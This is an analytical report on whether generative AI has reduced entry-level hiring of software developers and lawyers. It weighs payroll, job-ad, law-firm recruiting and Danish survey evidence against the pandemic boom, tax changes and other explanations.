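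But one year is a short basis for a projection. The largest gain was for interpersonal communication, where the projected share was 0% and the actual share was 20.9%. Beginners were unlikely to disappear entirely from ads that ask for communication skills, so most of that gain comes from an unrealistic projection.

Counts of ads that ask for AI skills are more informative, and they show that knowing how to build AI systems did not protect beginners from the slump. Between October 2022 and October 2024, junior software ads requiring at least one AI or machine-learning skill fell 46%, from 1,915 to 1,029, while senior ones fell 9%, from 4,338 to 3,934. (The paper gives these declines as 86.1% and 10.3% because it divides the differences by the later counts instead of the earlier ones.)

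In the largest fifth of firms, junior ads fell by about 20% relative to senior ads, compared with about 13% in the others. Westby and colleagues see this as a sign of AI, since large firms adopt new technology sooner. But the boom and slump could explain the gap just as well if the biggest firms hired the most graduates in 2021.

Results by industry don't clearly support either account. Relative junior ads fell by about 20% in industries with many software ads and by about 23% in those with very few, but by only about 4% in industries in between. The group with very few ads is small, so chance may explain part of this.

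### The pandemic boom

Employment at software firms grew unusually fast until 2022 and then stopped growing. The table gives average annual growth, in percent, from the government's survey of employers, as Crane and Soto report it.

| | Before the pandemic | February 2020 to October 2022 | Since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private employers | 1.62 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Coder-heavy industries | 3.78 | 4.66 | −1.00 |
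| Computer systems design | 3.25 | 3.87 | −1.25 |
| Software publishing | 8.79 | 10.42 | 0.05 |

When pandemic restrictions ended, people spent less time and money online, and advertising revenue fell at Google and Meta in 2022. Interest rates were rising, and investors were losing confidence in cryptocurrency businesses, which had attracted a lot of money. Crane and Soto estimate that by July 2025, employment in the coder-heavy industries was about where it would have been if pre-pandemic growth had continued. We would expect this if these industries had hired too many people and were returning to their earlier path, though Crane and Soto add that continued slow growth would eventually take employment below that path.

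Over-hiring therefore explains well why the industry stopped growing, but less well why coders fell behind their colleagues in the same industries. Coder employment was back on its pre-pandemic trend by late 2022, not above it, so there was no obvious sign that firms had over-hired coders in particular.

The boom may still exaggerate the fall among the youngest developers. By November 2022, young workers in occupations exposed to AI had as a whole lost their pandemic gains, but the software industry was still growing fast. If firms were employing unusually many young developers then, part of the later decline is a return to normal.

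The slump should have faded by now for developers aged 22 to 25. Anyone who was 23 in November 2022 is now over 25, so nearly all developers in this age group started work after the boom ended. Their low numbers reflect how few beginners firms have hired since then, not layoffs of people hired in 2021.

### The tax rule of 2022

Before 2022, American companies could deduct the whole cost of research and development from their taxable income in the year they spent the money. From that year, a 2017 tax law required them to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years. Software development usually counts as research, so the rule covered developers' salaries.

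Suppose a start-up earns $10 million and pays its developers $10 million. Under the old rule it would have had no taxable profit. If it can deduct only a fifth of the salaries in the first year, it has a taxable profit of $8 million and, at a rate of 21%, owes nearly $1.7 million in tax, although it has no money left. It can deduct the rest in later years, but a young company may not be able to wait.

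The rule took effect at the right time to explain the slump. Adjusting for industry growth cannot rule it out as a cause, because it made coders more expensive compared with other staff. Crane and Soto describe the evidence on the rule's effects as sparse. They cite one study that found it reduced research spending and a broader one that found no reduction in companies' own research. Their estimate for industries with few coders, where the rule should matter less, is almost as large as their estimate for coder-heavy industries.

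The tax rule also covered the salaries of both junior and senior developers, so it doesn't explain why employers favored experienced ones. It applied to research by mechanical engineers too, and their employers showed no such shift. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, yet more than a year later the Stanford dashboard still shows employment of young developers far below its 2022 level. The rule may have deepened the slump in 2022 and 2023, but it poorly explains what has happened to beginners since.

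Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation because it has lasted and, according to Lambert and Schindler, hurts beginners most. Developers rank near the top for both remote work and AI exposure, so studying them alone cannot separate the two effects.

### Who is getting hired in 2026

Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026) reports hiring counts compiled by the venture capital firm SignalFire. At twelve large technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, hiring of new graduates and other entry-level staff was about 65% lower than in 2019. At early-stage start-ups it was about 76% lower. Engineering hiring at the large companies had fallen by only 11%, and early-stage start-ups hired 7% more engineers in 2025 than in 2019.

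These figures come from an investor in the industry, not from official statistics. The entry-level count also covers jobs other than engineering, and the comparison with 2019 doesn't separate any effect of AI from the boom and the slump. But if the entry-level decline applies to engineers too, the large companies must be hiring a greater number of experienced engineers than in 2019. If 30 of every 100 engineers they hired in 2019 were beginners, a 65% fall would leave about 10. Total engineering hiring fell only to 89, so the number of experienced hires would have risen from 70 to about 79.

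The start-up figures also cover young people who join new companies, whom the payroll study misses. If SignalFire's counts are roughly right, new companies have not hired the beginners that older ones stopped hiring.

Overall demand for developers has begun to recover. SIEPR, citing Indeed's research, reports that job ads for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations over the year to mid-2026. Tech Times UK reported in October that American software listings had risen by 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles.

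AI companies account for little of this demand. In early 2026 Crane and Soto estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together employed fewer than 15,000 people, many of whom do not write code. Even six times that number, to allow for start-ups and AI groups at other large companies, would be less than 2% of American coders. Any recovery must therefore come mostly from ordinary employers.

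A hiring recovery makes it easier to tell the explanations apart. If employers raised the bar for beginners only because experienced developers were easy to find, they should lower it as developers become scarce again, as they did after earlier slumps. If they keep asking for more experience as openings increase, a weak job market can no longer be the reason, and AI and remote work become the leading candidates. Early signs point to this second outcome, since senior roles are leading the increase in listings and employment among the youngest developers has not recovered.

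## What has happened to junior lawyers

In their first years at a large firm, junior lawyers review documents, research points of law and write first drafts. Language models now do all of this well, so if AI is reducing entry-level hiring, law should be one of the first professions after software to show it.

The largest American law firms hired fewer new graduates in 2025, for the first time in more than a decade. But the graduating class had shrunk by about as much, and the firms had chosen most of those recruits in 2023, when few lawyers used AI at work.

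### How large firms recruit

American law students usually finish college at about 22, then spend three years in law school. Large firms recruit them well before they graduate, hiring them as paid "summer associates" between their second and third years and then deciding whether to offer them permanent jobs as entry-level associates. The National Association for Law Placement (NALP), which compiles law schools' surveys of their graduates, also surveys firms about recruiting. According to its *Law Student Recruiting Moves Earlier as Employer-Sponsored Hiring Expands, New Report Finds* (2026), firms made permanent offers to 97% of their summer associates in 2025, and students accepted 89% of those offers. A firm that wants fewer new lawyers therefore usually takes fewer summer associates the year before.

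Firms are also filling their summer places earlier. The share of offers they made before July, when students had only just finished their first year, rose from 34% in 2024 to 85% in 2025. A student who accepted in May 2025 will start work in the fall of 2027, more than two years after the firm decided to hire them.

Large firms want many beginners because the partners, who own the firm, profit from the associates working under them. Suppose a firm pays a new associate $225,000, spends another $225,000 on benefits, office space and training, and bills clients for 1,700 of the associate's hours at $500 each. The firm takes in $850,000 and the partners keep $400,000. If AI does the work that used to fill 500 of those hours, and the firm finds nothing else to bill for, the partners keep only $150,000. They then have a reason to hire fewer beginners and more lawyers with experience. They no longer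 have that reason if the firm raises its hourly rate or the associate takes on other billable work.

### The Class of 2025

Gray and Taylor (2026), in *Jobs & JDs Employment for the Class of 2025*, report from NALP's graduate data that firms of more than 500 lawyers hired 6,588 members of that class, about 540 (7.5%) fewer than the year before. Hiring at these firms had last fallen with the Class of 2014, when they took just over 3,950 graduates. They hired two-thirds more from the Class of 2025.

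Of the graduates whose employment status NALP knows, 92.8% had jobs, the second-highest rate on record. A record 84.6% had jobs for which they needed a law license or were expected to get one, which in practice means working as a lawyer.

Both things could happen because the class was smaller. The Class of 2025 had 36,206 members, 7.0% fewer than the 38,937 of the year before. The largest firms hired 6,588 of them (18.2%), compared with about 7,130 (18.3%) of the Class of 2024, so a graduate's chance of a job at one of these firms was almost the same in both years.

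The firms may still have wanted fewer beginners than before. They don't hire a fixed percentage of graduates, and if the class had been as large as the previous one, the same 6,588 jobs would have gone to only 16.9% of it. But many large firms recruit mainly among students with good grades at certain schools, and a smaller class contains fewer of these students. The data cannot separate a fall in demand from a shortage of the candidates these firms look for.

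The table shows where the class found work. Some of the changes are worked out from percentages and are approximate.

| Employer | Jobs, Class of 2025 | Change from Class of 2024 | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firms | 19,869 | −941 | −4.5 |
| of which firms of more than 500 lawyers | 6,588 | −540 | −7.5 |
| Government | 3,910 | −670 | −14.6 |
| of which federal | 692 | −407 | −37.0 |
| Judges (clerkships) | 3,253 | −290 | −8.3 |
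| Public interest | 2,945 | −475 | −13.9 |
| Business | 2,180 | −290 | −11.9 |
| Education | 445 | −39 | −8.1 |
| All employers | 32,619 | −2,716 | −7.7 |

The largest firms account for about a fifth of the lost jobs. Government, courts and public interest employers account for more than half, and much of that loss has a known cause other than AI. The Trump administration froze federal hiring in January 2025, and federal agencies withdrew job offers to students. Their Honors Programs, which recruit new lawyers, hired 317 members of the Class of 2024 and 50 from the Class of 2025. The administration also ended contracts with hundreds of nonprofits, many of which then hired fewer graduates or closed.

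Some of the students who lost federal jobs went to law firms. NALP's *U.S. Law Firm Lateral Hiring Shows Broad Growth in 2025* (2026) reports that 22% of law offices recruited third-year students in 2025, up from 14% the year before. It suggests that the sudden supply of good candidates was one reason. But the 316 offices in the survey hired only 161 people this way, so this recruiting barely affected total hiring.

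Most other sizes of law firm also hired fewer graduates, but the fall was smaller. Firms of 500 lawyers or fewer together hired about 400 fewer, a fall of roughly 3%, while the graduating class shrank by 7%. Firms of 101 to 250 lawyers hired more graduates than in any year since 2008. A general loss of demand for beginners would probably have hit these firms harder. However, the largest firms can best afford specialist AI tools, so an effect of AI would be expected there first.

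Nikia Gray, NALP's executive director, finds the business figure more suggestive. Business employers took 6.7% of employed graduates, the lowest share since the Class of 1989, and Gray thinks this fall, alongside the one in law firms, may point to structural change, possibly including generative AI. A simpler explanation is that fewer graduates need to take business jobs when jobs for lawyers are plentiful. About two-thirds of the business jobs do not require a law license, and most graduates would rather work as lawyers. A third of graduates in jobs where a law degree is only an advantage were looking for another job, compared with 4% of those working as lawyers. Plentiful jobs for lawyers would also explain why only 6.7% of all employed graduates were looking for a different job, the lowest percentage NALP has recorded.

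### New graduates and experienced lawyers

If firms were using AI in place of beginners, we would expect them to turn to lateral hires, lawyers with experience at another employer. The *Law School Hiring Report* (2026) from SurePoint, which sells software and data to law firms, counts both beginners and lateral hires among associates at the Am Law 200, the 200 American firms with the highest revenue.

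| Year | Entry-level associates | Lateral associates | Lateral share of hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,247 | 10,400 | 53% |
| 2022 | 7,489 | 8,941 | 54% |
| 2023 | 7,640 | 6,476 | 46% |
| 2024 | 7,417 | 7,000 | 49% |
| 2025 | 7,426 | 7,852 | 51% |

Entry-level hiring has barely changed since 2022. It was much higher in 2021, when firms were making up for recruiting they had missed in the first year of the pandemic. Lateral hiring rose by 12% in 2025 and overtook entry-level hiring. Laterals had also outnumbered entry-level hires in 2021 and 2022, by a wider margin, before ChatGPT could have affected firms' plans, so the 2025 figures don't necessarily show that firms now prefer experience, as much of the trade press concluded. SurePoint's *Law School to Law Firm* (2026), a set of webinar slides, concludes that AI has not yet slowed entry-level hiring.

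SurePoint's flat numbers and NALP's 7.5% fall can both be right because they cover different firms. SurePoint ranks firms by revenue and NALP groups them by number of lawyers, so a merger can move a firm from one NALP category to another. SurePoint also says that 17% of graduates joined the Am Law 200, but it divides by a class of 42,723, which it describes as 8% larger than the previous one. NALP counts 36,206 graduates, which would make the share 20.5%. NALP reports that the class shrank by 7%, and ABA Journal's *Fewer law school grads head to government, public interest or clerkship jobs*, which draws on American Bar Association data, reports the same decline.

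The worst figures for beginners come from another data company, Firm Prospects, which tracks 4,000 firms. ABA Journal's *Firms are pivoting toward associates with more experience, new report says* reports that 38% of associate hires in 2025 came straight from law school, down from 46% in each of the two previous years. Total associate hiring fell by about 5%, and The Law Reporters' *US Law Firms Increasingly Favour Experienced Lateral Hires Over Fresh Graduates* (2026) gives the new total as 24,441. These numbers imply that entry-level hiring fell from about 11,800 to 9,300, or by more than a fifth. NALP's count shows a much smaller fall of 4.5% in law firm jobs for new graduates. NALP knows the employment status of 97% of the class, so its count is probably the better guide to what happened to graduates.

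The NALP Foundation (2026), a research organization, surveyed 141 law firms in the United States and Canada. In 2025 the firms hired 3,296 laterals (lawyers who move from another employer) and 3,039 beginners, after hiring more beginners than laterals in 2024. The foundation describes the change as a return to the norm of earlier years.

NALP's lateral survey also shows a recovery from a slump. Lateral hiring of all lawyers, including partners, more than doubled in 2021, fell by 12% in 2022 and 35% in 2023, then grew by 14% in 2024 and 16% in 2025. Even so, firms and offices in the survey hired an average of 11.6 laterals in 2025, fewer than in any year from 2014 to 2022. Lateral hiring of partners grew as fast as that of associates, which suggests that firms were expanding in general.

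Lateral hiring is also a poor measure of how many lawyers the profession needs, because most laterals leave one firm to join another. If a hundred associates swap firms, the data show a hundred lateral hires, but the number of associates stays the same. Such moves are common. SurePoint finds that only about half of the associates Am Law 200 firms hire straight from law school are still at the same firm three years later. One firm can let others pay to train its lawyers, as many midsize firms do, but the profession as a whole has to hire beginners to get experienced lawyers.

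Artificial Lawyer's *New Associate Hiring is Flat* (2026) makes a better argument for an effect of AI. Am Law 200 revenue grew by tens of billions of dollars between 2022 and 2025, and a growing business would normally need more beginners. The trade site thinks AI probably plays some part by now, but notes that hiring went flat before firms used AI widely. It also suggests other reasons: clients dislike paying for inexperienced lawyers, lawyers hired from other firms bring in more money, and companies are doing more legal work in-house.

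Most of the recent revenue growth, however, came from higher prices, which don't require more lawyers. Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Eye Mergers Amid Modest Demand, Citi Finds* (2025) describes a survey of more than 200 firms by Citigroup, which lends to law firms. In the first nine months of 2025, the firms' revenue grew by 11.3%, but demand grew by only 1.9%, while rates rose by 9.6%. With so little extra work, a firm needs few extra people at any level, even without AI.

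### When firms made these decisions

Because firms recruit so early, entry-level hiring in a given year mostly reflects what they expected about two years before. The table matches each graduating class with the year firms recruited most of its summer associates. Offers and class sizes are per law office.

| Graduating class | Recruited in | Median number of offers | Summer at the firm | Average summer class |
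|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2022 | – | 2023 | 10 |
| 2025 | 2023 | 7 | 2024 | 9 |
| 2026 | 2024 | 6 | 2025 | 8 |
| 2027 | 2025 | 4 | 2026 | – |

The Class of 2025, whose hiring fell by 7.5% at the largest firms, was recruited in the year after ChatGPT came out, when few firms were using AI for much legal work. According to Mealey's *Law Firms' Junior Roles At Risk From AI, Report Says*, 91% of firms in Citigroup's survey from the year before the one above did not expect AI to change their leverage by 2026. If most firms held that view at the end of 2024, they are unlikely to have cut their 2023 recruiting because of AI.

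Law firms had a more ordinary reason than AI to hire fewer beginners. Above the Law's *Biglaw Summer Associate Recruiting Leaves OCI in the Dust* (2025) calls 2023 the most underwhelming recruiting cycle since the Great Recession. Firms had hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, and ABA Journal's *Didn't get a summer associate offer?* reports that this left them overstaffed. They also cut back on experienced lawyers. The Am Law 200 hired 28% fewer lateral associates in 2023 than in 2022, a larger cut than they later made in hiring beginners. Overstaffing would explain this pattern, whereas a firm replacing beginners with software would be expected to keep hiring experienced lawyers to use and check it.

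At the end of the summer of 2024, after two years of progress in AI, law firms offered permanent jobs to 97% of their summer associates. This is only moderate evidence that AI had not changed their hiring plans, since a firm that turns away many summer associates will find it harder to recruit the next class.

The Class of 2026 will probably do worse at large firms. NALP reports that the average summer class fell from nine to eight in 2025, the lowest since 2020, when many firms canceled or cut back their programs. James Leipold, a former head of NALP who now advises the Law School Admission Council, writes in *NALP: Accelerating Recruiting Trends Amidst Market Slowdown* that classes at the largest firms were the smallest since 2012. NALP's rounded averages suggest a fall of about 11%, but the true fall could be anywhere from zero to about a fifth. Firms recruited this class in 2024, when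 AI was still marginal to most of their work.

The Class of 2027 is the first whose recruiting AI could plausibly have affected on a large scale, and the evidence is mixed. The median office made only four offers, the fewest on record. But the total number of offers rose by 0.4%, and students accepted 52% of them, up from 49%, so the number of recruits should have grown by about 7%. The median can fall while the total holds steady if large offices make more offers and typical ones make fewer. If recruiting is moving to fewer, larger offices, the record low is weak evidence of how many beginners firms want.

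Summer classes may also become a less reliable guide to hiring. Bloomberg Government's *Cooley Dials Down Recruiting Pressure Cooker for Summer Program* reports that Cooley, a large firm, expects its 2027 summer class to be 30 to 40% smaller than its 2026 one, but its 2028 class of new associates to be at least as large as before. It plans to fill the gap by recruiting more students later in law school. NALP began its next survey of summer recruiting in July 2026, and a drop in summer hiring in its results may not mean that firms are hiring fewer new associates.

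### What firms expect AI to do

The evidence that AI will reduce entry-level hiring is stronger in law firms' plans than in their past hiring. In Citigroup's December 2025 survey, 86% of large firms planned to increase their number of associates through 2027, but only 37% planned larger summer classes. Gretta Rusanow, who heads Citigroup's law firm advisory services, expects AI to eliminate tens of thousands of hours of work that would have gone to first- and second-year associates. The share of large firms expecting AI to affect their leverage, the ratio of other lawyers to equity partners, rose from 43% to 63% in a year.

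The survey doesn't show that most firms intend to cut their classes, because a firm that doesn't plan a larger class may still plan one of the same size. The firms also can't all carry out their plans at once. If nearly every large firm wants more associates and few want more beginners, they will have to hire experienced lawyers from smaller firms, government and companies, or persuade their own associates to stay longer. If they can't, they will need to recruit more graduates. Brad Hildebrandt, who co-wrote the Citigroup report, does not expect firms to lay off associates because of AI, and thinks they will do different work.

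Law firms seem to be preparing for the possibility that they will need fewer lawyers. David Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that firms are racing to capture what their lawyers know and build it into AI systems and self-service tools for clients (*AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline*, 2026). Such systems could eventually reduce demand for experienced lawyers as well as beginners, though the article is mainly about the risk that new lawyers will lose the routine work they learn from.

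LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (2026) describes MinterEllison as the first major Australian law firm to admit that AI is reducing its graduate hiring. But according to Neely (2026), in *Legal AI raises US$550m as firms cut graduate intakes*, the firm said only that it was cutting its intake partly because AI was changing its business. Companies sometimes credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway, as the layoffs at Block suggest, and a law firm that sells advice on technology may want to appear advanced. Still, this is direct testimony from an employer about beginners, which the American data lack.

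Leipold makes a stronger claim about American firms in *The Job Market for New Law Grads*, writing that uncertainty about AI has caused a significant contraction in recruiting at large firms. This could be true of the classes that firms are recruiting now, since a firm choosing associates two years ahead has to guess what AI will do by the time they arrive. But it fits the Class of 2025 poorly. Gray asks whether the fall is a temporary correction after several exceptional years or the start of a lasting change that AI is partly driving. Above the Law says it is far too early to call AI the cause.

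### Why payroll studies miss new lawyers

The studies that found the fall among young workers provide almost no evidence about lawyers. A student who goes straight through college and law school graduates at about 25, starts work a few months later, and soon turns 26. Many students take a year or more off before law school, so they start work later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll group of 22-to-25-year-olds therefore contains very few lawyers, and the Census Bureau's group of 22-to-24-year-olds contains almost none. Most new lawyers in the payroll data are in the 26-to-30 group, along with associates who have several years of experience, so a fall in entry-level hiring would be hard to see even if researchers looked at lawyers separately.

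A further difficulty is that exposure scores differ on how much of a lawyer's work AI can do. The 2023 scores by Eloundou and colleagues rank lawyers fairly low for an office profession. Much of a lawyer's job is negotiating, advising clients and appearing in court, which a chatbot can't do. Computer and mathematical occupations average 0.741, the highest of any broad group, according to Frank and colleagues.

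Researchers also disagree about single tasks. In the 2023 scores, presenting cases to judges and juries gets half credit, as something AI could speed up with the right software. In Mouchel and colleagues' newer index it scores zero, along with more than 3,000 other tasks that previously got half credit. *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023) instead ranks occupations by how much their work relies on language-related abilities. It places lawyers near the top, at 50th, just inside the group that includes telemarketers, judges and most university teachers.

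If the studies included lawyers, the effect on the results would depend on how exposed to AI lawyers were ranked. If they were ranked as highly exposed, steady legal hiring would count against the claim that AI is displacing beginners. If they were ranked lower, the same hiring would make the less exposed occupations look healthier and widen the gap between them and the more exposed ones.

Payroll records could be more useful for studying paralegals and legal assistants, who often start at 22 and do more routine work than lawyers. In Citigroup's survey, 36% of large firms expect generative AI to affect how they staff their non-lawyer roles, nearly double the share a year earlier. Any cuts so far have not been large enough to shrink the industry. Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October* reports that legal employers added 2,400 jobs in October 2026, taking the total to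 a record. That total includes both lawyers and support staff, so growth in one group could hide losses in the other.

### How the case compares with that for developers

The evidence that AI has displaced beginners is much weaker for lawyers than for software developers. Young developers' employment has fallen over several years while older developers' has grown, and coders have fallen behind their colleagues even in industries that the technology slump did not affect. The evidence for lawyers is one year's fall in law firm hiring, and even at the largest firms, where hiring fell most steeply, the drop was about the same size as the drop in the number of graduates.

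Junior job ads for developers fell by 14 to 15% relative to senior ones in the year after ChatGPT's release. The closest measure for lawyers is the number of entry-level associates that firms hire for every 100 laterals, who are experienced associates from other firms. At Am Law 200 firms, that number was 84 in 2022, 118 in 2023 and 95 in 2025. It has fallen since 2023 but is still higher than before ChatGPT. The comparison with developers is rough because firms can change lateral hiring within months, while most beginners who start in a given year accepted their jobs about two years earlier. The 2023 rise therefore reflects both a class recruited during the boom and a sudden cut in lateral hiring.

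Because of the same delay, steady hiring so far is weak evidence that AI won't displace junior lawyers. A software company that decides it needs fewer beginners can stop advertising at once, and the effect soon shows up in payroll data. A law firm that made the same decision in early 2025 would still have honored its earlier offers, and its entry-level class would not shrink until the fall of 2027.

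By then, a rise in the number of graduates will make the data harder to interpret. SurePoint, citing the Law School Admission Council, reports that 49,783 students started law school in 2025, 11% more than the year before and the most since 2012. If the Class of 2028 is a fifth larger than the Class of 2025, and the largest firms again hire 6,588 graduates, the share of the class they hire will fall from 18% to 15% even though they have cut no jobs.

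## Do firms that adopt AI hire fewer juniors?

Most studies of young workers sort occupations by how much of the work AI could do, so they can't show whether the employers that hired fewer beginners were the ones using AI. If AI is the cause, junior hiring should have fallen further at firms that use it than at similar firms that don't. American résumé data fit this prediction, but official Danish records show almost no difference between the two groups.

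### American firms that recruit people to install AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares American firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not. The two Harvard researchers circulated the study in August 2025 and revised it in May 2026. They used résumés and job ads from Revelio Labs, covering 65 million workers at 281,000 firms from 2015 to March 2025, and defined juniors as Lambert and Schindler did.

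No register lists which firms use AI, so the researchers inferred adoption from job ads. They searched nearly 199 million ads for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering" and found about 603,000 matches. A language model then identified about 132,000 of these that sought someone to build generative AI into the firm's work. Any firm that had posted at least one such ad by March 2025 counts as an adopter. Adopters make up 3.7% of the firms (10,433) but about 16% of employment in the data.

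As a check, the researchers looked at how employees described their own jobs online. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share of descriptions that mention generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms. The ads therefore seem to identify firms where people use AI more, but these firms also differ from the rest in other ways.

| | Adopters | Other firms |
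|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 546 | 108 |
| Juniors as a share of staff | 41% | 55% |
| Share of juniors in highly exposed jobs | 47% | 22% |
| Share of firms in the information industry | 24% | 6% |
| Share of firms in professional services | 28% | 15% |

From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms. It began to fall behind at adopters in the first quarter of 2023, and six quarters later the gap was about 9%. The first version of the study estimated the gap at 7.7%. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so.

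The loss was concentrated in the jobs that AI can do most of. At adopters, junior employment in highly exposed jobs fell by about 7% relative to the least exposed jobs between late 2022 and early 2025, after allowing for the same difference at other firms. Displacement by AI would produce this pattern, but the end of a hiring boom could too. On the same measure, these junior jobs had grown by about 14% between 2018 and late 2022, so the fall reversed only about half of that growth.

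Adopters shrank their junior ranks by hiring less. After the start of 2023 they hired about 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter, relative to other firms, and about 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger put the drop in hiring at about 80%, but they divide it by 5.06, the average number of junior hires per quarter across all firms, most of which are small. Adopters hire about 30 people a quarter, half of them junior, so their drop is closer to 25%. In the first version of their paper, Hosseini and Lichtinger divided by the adopters' own average and got 22%. The smaller figure also fits the headcounts. An average adopter has about 225 juniors, and a net loss of three a quarter comes to 18 after six quarters, or 8%.

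The researchers also checked what adopters ask juniors to do. They matched job ads from 1,000 firms to O\*NET's list of tasks and compared ads from before and after ChatGPT's release. Tasks with high AI exposure scores became rarer in adopters' junior ads, relative to other firms' junior ads, but not in adopters' senior ads. The result for juniors is only marginally significant, but it is still useful evidence because a general slump in hiring would not obviously remove these particular tasks from junior jobs.

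The timing is harder to explain. A firm that first advertised for AI staff in March 2025 counts as an adopter for the whole period, including early 2023. Before 2023 only about 30 firms a month posted their first such ad, so about 500 of the 10,433 adopters had done so by the end of 2022. Yet junior employment across the group began to fall in early 2023.

Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore ran a second test, dating each firm's adoption by its first ad and tracking junior employment before and after it. Junior employment was flat for the eight quarters before the ad, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after eight quarters.

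The two results don't fit together well. By mid-2024, when the whole group was 9% behind, only about 40% of the adopters had posted their first ad at least two quarters earlier. If junior employment holds steady for the first two quarters after that ad, it would have had to fall by more than 20% at those firms to put the whole group 9% behind. In the second test, the fall is 8% after two full years. Some of the mismatch may come from the method, because the second test adjusts for each firm's usual size and the first does not. But much of the early decline probably happened at firms that had not yet adopted AI by this measure.

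### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Statistics Denmark to survey workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of AI. They included software developers, accountants, customer support specialists, lawyers and teachers. The survey drew about 25,000 complete responses at the end of 2023 and about as many a year later. The researchers linked each person's answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation through December 2024. An earlier version of the study circulated as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

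By late 2024, about 43% of employers encouraged staff to use chatbots and about 6% banned them. Where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Where the employer encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and trained staff, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily.

Early-career employment fell in several of these occupations in Denmark too, including software development, customer support, law and marketing. Early-career workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8%, between October 2022 and December 2024. But the share fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than a third of a point. Since 43% of workplaces encourage chatbots, their use could account for at most 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points of the 0.6, or less than a quarter.

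Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use stayed within 2% of the level predicted by the comparison, and hires, departures and existing staff's hours followed the same trends as elsewhere. Even workplaces that also provided a company chatbot and training showed no detectable effect on early-career jobs. Chatbot users' pay changed by no more than 2%, and 97.7% of users said that AI had not affected their earnings.

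Work did change inside the firms. About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 8% of users had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, such as checking AI output, even where employers did not encourage chatbot use, compared with about 17% where employers did. Users were also more likely than other workers to have changed occupation, most clearly into IT support, which shows that the data can reveal an effect of chatbots where there is one.

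The main weakness is that the estimates for the 11 individual occupations are imprecise. None shows a significant effect, but they could miss a moderate loss of junior jobs in software alone.

Executives in larger countries give a similar account. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey by Yotzov and colleagues cited by Humlum and Vestergaard, found that most of the firms it covered in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia had adopted generative AI but saw little effect on employment. This is weak evidence about junior hiring, because executives thinking about total staff may not notice a few unfilled junior posts.

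### Four problems with comparing adopters and non-adopters

Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider comparisons like these promising but name four difficulties, which they credit to *AI and Labor Around the World* (2026) by Chandar and Klein Teeselink. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, researchers measure adoption badly, firms change their behavior before they adopt, and AI also affects firms that don't adopt it. All four can make AI's effect look larger or smaller than it is.

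#### Firms choose to adopt

Firms that adopt AI may have been on a different path already. If they are better run and growing faster, they will hire more juniors than other firms regardless of AI, which hides displacement. If they are technology firms recovering from over-hiring, they will hire fewer, and the difference will be wrongly attributed to AI. Danish pay data show how a simple comparison can mislead. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, but the gap was already that large before ChatGPT existed.

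Causation can also run the other way. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on forecasting AI's effects on work, labor shortages and rising wages can lead firms to invest in AI. A firm that bought AI because it could not find enough juniors would look like a firm that replaced them with AI.

Hosseini and Lichtinger reply that adopters' total job ads fell too, which points to weaker demand for workers rather than a shortage of them. They also found that adopters had not cut staff more than other firms after interest-rate shocks between 2015 and 2021. Like the Stanford team's interest-rate test, this relies on how employers behaved before the steep rate increases of 2022.

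Their adjustment for industry is also coarse. It uses broad sectors, so it groups law firms and accountants with computer systems design firms, which grew quickly in the pandemic and then shrank. If adopters in that group are mostly technology firms, the estimate still includes much of the technology slump.

The Danish comparison is less exposed to this problem. Once occupation is taken into account, firm traits such as age, size and productivity explain only 1.3% of the differences in whether employers encourage chatbots. Similar firms made different choices, which makes the comparison closer to an experiment, although the firms may still differ in ways the records don't capture.

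#### Adoption is hard to measure

Using job ads to identify AI adopters misses firms that only buy AI subscriptions for their staff, so those firms are counted in the comparison group. If they also hire fewer juniors, junior hiring falls in both groups, and the gap between them understates AI's effect.

Ads can also mislead in the other direction. The language model was instructed to exclude firms that produce AI, but it accepted some ads from firms that install AI for their clients. One of the two examples in the first version is an ad from Genesis10, an IT consulting company. Firms like this sell to industries that cut back after the pandemic, so they may have hired fewer juniors because they lost customers.

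The Danish survey measures use more directly, but the workplaces it compares don't differ greatly in how many workers use chatbots. Where employers only encouraged chatbots, 76% of workers had used one, compared with 41% where employers did nothing. If a workplace where all staff used chatbots lost 10% of its junior jobs, and workplaces with fewer users lost proportionally less, the encouraging workplaces would lose 7.6% and the others 4.1%, a gap of 3.5%. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out only gaps above about 4% (a third of a point out of 8), so they could miss an effect of this size.

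That example works only if junior jobs depend on how many employees have tried a chatbot. But employers decide whom to hire, and an employer that actively promotes AI seems more likely to plan for fewer trainees than one whose staff use it on their own. If so, the Danish comparison is the right one.

#### Firms act before they adopt

Hosseini and Lichtinger think firms cut junior hiring because they expected AI to take over the work, which would explain why junior employment fell so soon after ChatGPT's release. Mentions of AI in companies' earnings calls began to rise in late 2022 and had tripled by the second quarter of 2023. In 2023 Reuters reported that IBM was pausing hiring as it planned to replace 7,800 jobs with AI. But the researchers acknowledge that they cannot test this directly, and the experiment that Frank and colleagues cite counts against it.

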